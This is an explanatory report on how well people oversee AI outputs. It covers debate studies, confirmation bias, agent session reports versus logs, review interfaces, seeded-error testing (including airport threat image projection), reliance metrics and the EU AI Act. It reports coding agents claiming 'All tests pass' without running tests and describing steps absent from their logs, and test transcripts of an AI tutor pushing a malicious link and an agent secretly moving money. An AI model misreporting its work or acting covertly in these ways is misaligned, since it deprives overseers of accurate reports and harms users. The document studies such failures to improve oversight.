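*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which judges did better with debate than with a consultant who argued for the right answer only half the time. This is a weak baseline, because a judge who always believes such a consultant scores 50%. In ordinary use, a model argues for the answer it favours and is usually right, so believing it works much better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with this stronger baseline, using weak language models as judges. Debate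 had no consistent advantage overall, helping judges when the model under review was wrong but hurting them when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues ran a similar test with people. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them also read a model's argument for each answer before the conversation. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

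People working alone were right 55% of the time. After the conversation they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had also read both arguments, though the difference between 69% and 73% could be due to chance. Copying the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

The two arguments did seem to help on the questions where help mattered most, those the model got wrong. People who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on these questions, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance. The arguments also made the probabilities people gave for their answers less accurate, probably because the model was right three times in four, so trusting it usually led to the right answer.

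Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a catch rate of about 38%. The overall accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of about 18%, so d′ was only about 0.6. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model's output in the conversation had included an argument for the right answer. In another 40, people got contradictory statements from the model or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways.

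### Judges who already believe the answer

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions in much the same fields over several weeks. For each question, people first rated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave new probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave their final probabilities. The researchers told them that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

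Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, one question was about the exact meaning of the verb. This group got 73% of the answers right and the other group 74%, so the questions did not help. In the first wave of participants, they were associated with slightly lower accuracy. In the second, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, there was no reliable difference.

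More worryingly, doing research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what people already believe. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

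Finding no contradiction is a fair reason to become somewhat more confident. But someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as they did more research, or at worst stay equally confident. The rise in confidence therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to supporting details or too little to conflicting ones. Alternatively, the available sources may have been misleading. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and whatever misled it may have misled people too.

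Poor guidance may also have contributed. In the shorter published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for those 12 items were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that cannot identify why its answer is wrong will struggle to direct a reviewer to the problem.

Ten more people did the research without any AI and were right 73% of the time. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result makes it hard to argue that seeing the answer first helped.

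The experiment matters for oversight because reviewers often know or can guess a model's answer in advance. Someone judging whether a capable model's claim to be safe is truthful already knows the claim, and may have seen the model be right about many other things. If a debate is then held, the judge starts out favouring one side. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing oversight methods on people who have already seen the model's answer, and comparing the results with those of a judge who simply believes the answer.

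The comparison also guards against misleading successes. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model did better on difficult questions than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who ended with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.6). They suspect that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. The difference could also have arisen because harder questions led to longer conversations.

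Deferring in this way works only while people know things that the model does not. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and a model gets 45 of the other 60 right. Together they score 85, although the person has caught no errors by examining the model's reasoning. If a later model knows nearly everything the person knows, the advantage disappears, and the person accepts almost every mistake the model still makes.

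### Showing the two likeliest answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for such complementary knowledge in 1,886 questions from nine collections. Some questions tested specialist knowledge, others required searching for facts or reading long stories, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer models have since surpassed.

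Excluding one collection that the AI had almost mastered, the AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the majority vote of crowdworkers on 49.9%. The majority vote was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%. On the transcripts, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

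Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the AI split the question into subtasks. The table shows people's accuracy on 122 test questions. The AI alone got 46 of them right (37.7%).

| Help | All 122 questions | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
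|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

With two answers to choose from, people improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Overall, they did no better than the AI alone. The display worked best when it gave people something to look for, such as a claim about a character that they could check in a long story. It worked worst on tedious questions, where people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, and on a few questions of taste, such as which caption was funnier. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

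Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, because people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI's main answer was wrong. It was not over-reliance by the stricter definition, because people with the AI's help did no worse on those questions than people without it. Those who rejected the suggestions were right only 29% of the time, so many of them may have doubted the AI but been unable to find the answer.

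### Splitting a question into subtasks

GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, nine on average, and gave an answer and a confidence score for each. Reviewers saw the whole list and had to answer the subtasks on which the AI's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The AI then combined everything into a final answer. In principle, this lets people contribute to a problem too large for them to solve whole.

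The results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows how many of the 122 test questions people answered correctly with each method, based on majority votes.

| Task | Questions | People without help | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
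| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

The method suits searches for facts. For example, to find a politician who took office in the year of two other events, a person can look up each event separately. The gain on the stories, however, is weak evidence about human review, because the AI passed almost none of those subtasks to people and the final score was the same as the AI's own.

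That arrangement failed on some of the science questions, where the AI answered every subtask with high confidence, without prompting people for input, and still reached the wrong conclusion. Reviewers could correct any subtask, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to.

Splitting the question made matters worse on deception, because the AI divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

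Random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero out of 17 suggests that the final answers often failed to address the question. Xu and colleagues propose telling the AI to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, such as whether each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. This might fix the problem, but the reviewer would still rely on an AI to decide which questions to ask.

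### What an agent's report leaves out

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and searching the web. It may work for hours while the person does something else, and at the end it writes a message about what it did. This message is the main thing many people review.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the automatic logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and its final report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

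A summary has to leave most things out, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reports were faulty. The amount left out was also a poor predictor of problems with the code. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code than in other sessions.

In some reports, agents also claimed results for which the log held no evidence. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, without running them. In another, the agent wrote that it had submitted its changes for review, but the log contained no such step. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. A simple search for file names and commands had failed to settle these 99, so the share of all claims with support may be quite different.

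About a third of all claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug. Reviewers most need to check these claims, but they are the hardest to check from a list of actions. A log can show that the agent edited a file, but a reviewer needs a test run to know whether the edit worked.

When an agent followed its original plan, its report matched what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because it sorts every step into one of six types, such as reading or writing, and most reports make few claims. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who compares the report with the plan may find that they agree even when the agent did not follow the plan.

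Some reviewers do rely on agents' plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite these interviews as evidence that developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

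### Whether people catch mistakes in agents' logs

The full log contains what the report omits, but few people want to read it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action, and screenshots.

Noticing a problem did not always lead participants to correct it. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

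Next, the researchers asked 12 people to judge finished tasks with one of three summaries beside the log. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot. A checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
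|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones. People's explanations make the difference more believable, though. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the agent had approached the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes that judgement more likely, but an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price at one of them.

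The final experiment is the best test because each task appeared with both displays. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the ordinary log and four with an improved version that added the checklist and assumptions, linked to highlighted passages and screenshots. Half of the results were wrong. Participants judged 73% of results correctly with the ordinary log and 77% with the improved one.

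The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct results, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary log. The improved display helped people catch errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But it made them more confident in the wrong results they accepted, raising their average confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

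The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met received a tick. Software that builds a checklist from an agent's log could repeat the agent's mistakes.

Showing people the web pages themselves avoids some of this dependence. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web tasks and judged that only a quarter of an agent's steps mattered for checking its answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends. Their software picks out the pages that matter and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the reviewer can see the city in the search box and correct it there.

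In a study with 14 people, the software reduced effort and the time people took on the tasks they completed correctly, but this does not show that they caught more mistakes. The software also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary, and a reviewer given only the selected pages would see no sign that any were missing.

### Approval prompts

Many agents also ask for permission before certain actions, so that a person can prevent a mistake rather than discover it later. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to them. This fits the experiments on rare errors, but it is based on reports from users and developers, not on measurements of how often people catch harmful actions.

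A calculation shows how difficult the reviewer's position is. Suppose one in 200 of the agent's requests is for a harmful action, and the reviewer has the same d′ of 1.13 as in the earlier examples. If they consider a missed error 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, as before, their best strategy catches only about 1% of the harmful actions. If they consider it 500 times as bad, their best strategy catches about 92%, but it also refuses about 60% of the harmless requests, and few people would keep using an agent they had to refuse so often.

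Asking less often would help if the remaining prompts covered the actions that mattered. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied coding sessions containing 355,942 actions, of which only 0.3% matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An agent that asked only about these would interrupt its user about once every five sessions. The list would miss some harmful actions, such as an ordinary edit to the wrong file, and the user would then have to find the mistake in the report or the log.

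## Designing and testing a review interface

The designer of a tool for human oversight has to decide which of an agent's actions need approval, which errors matter most, what reviewers see first, what stays hidden until they have answered, how they reach the sources, and how much work it takes to reject something. Most experiments varied these features one at a time, but features can interfere with each other, as explanations did with links in the study by Kim and colleagues. Any design that combines them therefore needs its own test.

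### One draft from start to finish

In an invented example, a clinic uses a model to turn doctors' notes into medication instructions for patients. One note reads: "Methotrexate 10 mg once a week. Start when Monday's blood results are back and normal. Call us about fever or mouth ulcers." The model writes: "Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week, starting on Monday. Call us if you get mouth ulcers."

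The dose is right, but the patient might start before anyone has seen the blood results. The draft also leaves out fever, which can be a sign of serious infection in someone taking this drug.

The clinic first lists the errors that could harm a patient, such as a wrong dose, wrong timing or a missing warning. Clumsy wording is not on the list, so reviewers don't need to spend time on it.

Pharmacists cannot check every draft closely, so the clinic needs rules for which ones they see. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose such rules for medication instructions. A person must review a draft before release if it contains safety-critical text, if automatic checks find that it contradicts the prescription data, or if the checks are very uncertain. The system records why each draft was sent for review, and supervisors watch for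 changes in how often drafts are sent. Jerry and colleagues built the system but report no tests with users.

In the example, the dose and frequency match the prescription, so the automatic checks find nothing wrong. The draft goes to a pharmacist anyway because methotrexate is on the clinic's list of dangerous drugs. Pharmacists also review a random sample of the remaining drafts so the clinic can find errors its rules miss.

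At first the pharmacist sees only the doctor's note and two questions: when should the patient start the drug, and what should make them call? The pharmacist types "after normal blood results" and "fever or mouth ulcers". The clinic wrote these questions in advance for each dangerous drug, because a model that misinterpreted the note might generate the wrong ones.

If answering takes 40 seconds per draft, covering all of the clinic's 1,000 weekly drafts would take 11 hours, while covering only the 150 about dangerous drugs would take less than two.

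The draft then appears, with each instruction next to the matching sentence of the note and the pharmacist's answers above. "Starting on Monday" is now beside "Start when Monday's blood results are back and normal". A separate list shows anything in the note that the draft seems to omit. The software might wrongly match the two warnings and leave fever off the list, but fever still appears in the pharmacist's answer. One click opens the patient's full record, in case the note itself is wrong.

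The pharmacist marks each instruction "right" or "wrong". Neither option is preselected, each takes one click, and no button approves the whole draft. A colleague writes the corrections, as Beck and colleagues suggested for the emissions figures.

A second model also checks the draft, but the interface hides its verdict until the pharmacist has finished. If the model reports a problem that the pharmacist missed, the pharmacist looks again, but if it approves something the pharmacist rejected, the rejection stands until another person has reviewed it. This rule will preserve some false alarms, but it keeps the pharmacist from dropping a correct objection because the model disagreed.

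### Testing with seeded errors

The clinic can test the design with seeded errors, which are known mistakes inserted into real drafts. One group of pharmacists reviews the drafts with the new interface. An unassisted group provides the baseline by reviewing the same drafts with only the record. After a pharmacist responds to a seeded error, the software reveals it and restores the original draft so that the error never reaches a patient.

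The seeded errors should resemble the model's real ones. Past corrections are a convenient source, but they include only errors that somebody caught. The clinic should also have experts slowly re-check a random sample of approved drafts, and seed the kinds of error they find. Seeded errors should be about as rare as real ones, or reviewers will probably do better in the test than at work.

The clinic should report results separately for drafts the second model judged correctly and drafts it judged incorrectly. Only the pharmacist can catch errors that the second model approves, and an overall average can hide how often the pharmacist misses them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7%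 with them, so the improvement did not come from catching more of its errors.

The catch rate and false-alarm rate also need to be set against time. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and compare two interfaces:

| Interface | Time per draft | Catch rate | Errors caught per hour | Errors caught in 1,000 drafts | Hours for 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 45 seconds | 44% | 1.8 | 22 | 12.5 |
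| Careful | 90 seconds | 60% | 1.2 | 30 | 25 |

If the clinic has more drafts than its staff can review, they catch more errors in the time available with the quick interface. If a pharmacist must approve every draft before it goes out, the pharmacist misses eight fewer errors with the careful interface, and the clinic has to decide whether catching those eight is worth 12.5 hours.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors and 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and reviewers missed about 20. This works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the seeded ones, and subtle real errors may well be harder.

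### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose reviewers currently catch 44% of errors, as the experts in EduPanel did, and the clinic wants to know whether a new interface raises this to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real (the test's power). The number of judgements of seeded errors needed in each group is

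n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.44, p₂ is 0.60 and p̄ is their average, 0.52. The bell curve gives 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% power. The result is about 152.

This formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but a careful reviewer will tend to do well on many errors and a hurried one badly. Ten judgements by one person therefore provide less information than one judgement each by ten people. If each reviewer sees m seeded errors, and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer, the clinic has to multiply n by

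1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the clinic needs 289 judgements per group. If 5% of the drafts contain errors, each group has to review about 5,800 drafts, which takes 97 hours at one minute per draft.

| Seeded errors per reviewer | Judgements needed per group | Reviewers per group | Drafts per group at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
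| 5 | 213 | 43 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 289 | 29 | 5,800 |
| 20 | 441 | 23 | 9,200 |

Having more reviewers each work for less time reduces the total work, but short sessions cannot show whether attention fades over a long day. At a 1% error rate, the test in the middle row would require about 29,000 drafts per group. Raising the error rate for the test would reduce that number, but a different interface may do best when errors are rare.

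The seeded errors also have to vary, because if all 29 reviewers see the same ten, the result may depend more on those errors than on the interface. Small clinics could pool their tests, or they could have each pharmacist use both interfaces, in random order and on different drafts, to reduce the effect of differences between pharmacists.

By this standard, many of the experiments on review displays were too small to rule out a useful improvement.

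### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice often measure appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Simple agreement with the AI is a poor measure because people may have reached the same answer by themselves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, see the advice, and answer again. They then calculate two rates:

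Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In an invented example, the AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong.

| AI's answer | Reviewer's first answer | Questions | Final answers right |
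|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

RAIR is 12 / 20, or 60%, and RSR is 7 / 10, or 70%. The reviewer's accuracy rises from 70% alone to 79% with the AI, but the AI alone scores 80%. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, so this reviewer's reliance narrowly falls short.

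RSR leaves out the last row of the table, the ten questions that both the reviewer and the AI got wrong, and this is a serious gap for oversight. The RSR is 70%, but the reviewer catches only 7 of the AI's 20 errors, a catch rate of 35%. The more a model knows that its reviewer does not, the more of its errors will fall into the last row. Anyone testing an oversight tool should therefore report the catch rate as well.

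In their experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05), while RSR fell from 72% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that people were not simply following the AI more often. That may be right, but the data are also compatible with a fall in RSR of about 10 points.

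The two rates can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations without them, but a lower RSR than no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Studies also use "over-reliance" for different measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. One formula they list for over-reliance takes the number of correct first answers that became wrong because of the AI and divides it by the number of initial disagreements. In the example above, that is 3 / 30, or 10%. Another common approach counts how often people end up with the AI's wrong answer, which gives 13 / 20, or 65%, for the same reviewer. Over-reliance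 in the strict sense lowered the reviewer's accuracy on the AI's errors from 50% to 35%.

Twenty of the 22 studies asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and 20 used novices. Answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, so these studies may underestimate over-reliance in tools that show the AI's answer immediately. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate unassisted group for comparison, but then they can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

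### Projected threats in airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

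*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bags carried one. The paper compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real items. Those whose projected catch rate was one standard deviation higher had 46% higher odds of passing a covert test, which is the difference between the average covert catch rate of 79% and a rate of about 85%. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure a real skill. But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so the projected rate overstates the share of real threats they would find.

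Judging one person takes many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. It took about 100 projected threats per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

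k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, reaching 0.9 takes nearly four times as many threats as reaching 0.7. If a pharmacist reviews 50 drafts a day and 2% of them contain seeded errors, the pharmacist would need 100 working days to see the first 100 drafts with seeded errors.

Over the four years, the screeners' average catch rate rose above 90%, and their scores became less useful for telling them apart. The screeners may have improved, or may have learned to recognise pictures they had seen before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average approaches 90%.

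Projected threats can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 images, about one in six of which contained visible flaws. In some, a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found such misaligned threats more easily, but the researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A seeded error in text could also stand out if a person wrote it in a different style from the model's. The clinic could check for this by asking experts to guess which errors are seeded.

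The airport system records only whether screeners catch or miss projected threats. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on these results, so screeners have a reason to flag more bags. A review tool should also record false alarms.

Airports also use projection to keep screeners alert, by making threats less rare and giving regular feedback. This may work, but neither of these studies compared screeners working with and without projection. The rising catch rate at the airport is weak evidence, since experience, training and familiar pictures could all explain it. Bursts of frequent targets did help in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, but they also raised false alarms. The case for using seeded errors to measure performance is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to keep people alert.

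Even after a good result, the clinic needs to retest with new seeded errors when the model is updated, because the new version will make different errors. It should also retest once reviewers have gained experience, because the advantage of evidence-only displays in the DeepMind study faded with practice.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon impose legal requirements on some reviewers' tools. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of regulated products. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Many ordinary tools for reviewing code or labelling data would probably fall outside the article.

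Under the EU AI Act, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. Providers must also enable the people responsible for oversight to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

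These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as education and asylum will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so companies still have little official guidance on what makes a good oversight interface.

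Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can easily enforce the duty on awareness. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision does not prove automation bias, since a careful reviewer can also make a mistake. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-creating those decisions in an experiment after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine records to see, for example, whether a reviewer approved decisions too quickly to have read them.

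Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act divides responsibility badly. It mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls some of its causes, such as workload and training. For example, a hospital could buy a well-designed tool but give its staff only ten seconds to review each case. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Article 26 as requiring deployers to address automation bias too, although the article does not mention it.

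Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty with a notice that people tend to trust AI too much, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The mixed results of general warnings support their view. They also warn that a provider could protect itself by designing a system that encourages people to reject its output, while the deployer and the people affected are harmed by the extra mistakes.

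Testing reviewers on outputs with planted errors would give providers and deployers better evidence than a notice would. Before selling a system, a provider could measure how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they flag correct outputs. A deployer could repeat the test with its own staff and workload. A low catch rate would show that the oversight was not working, but it would prove automation bias only if a group working without the system did better.
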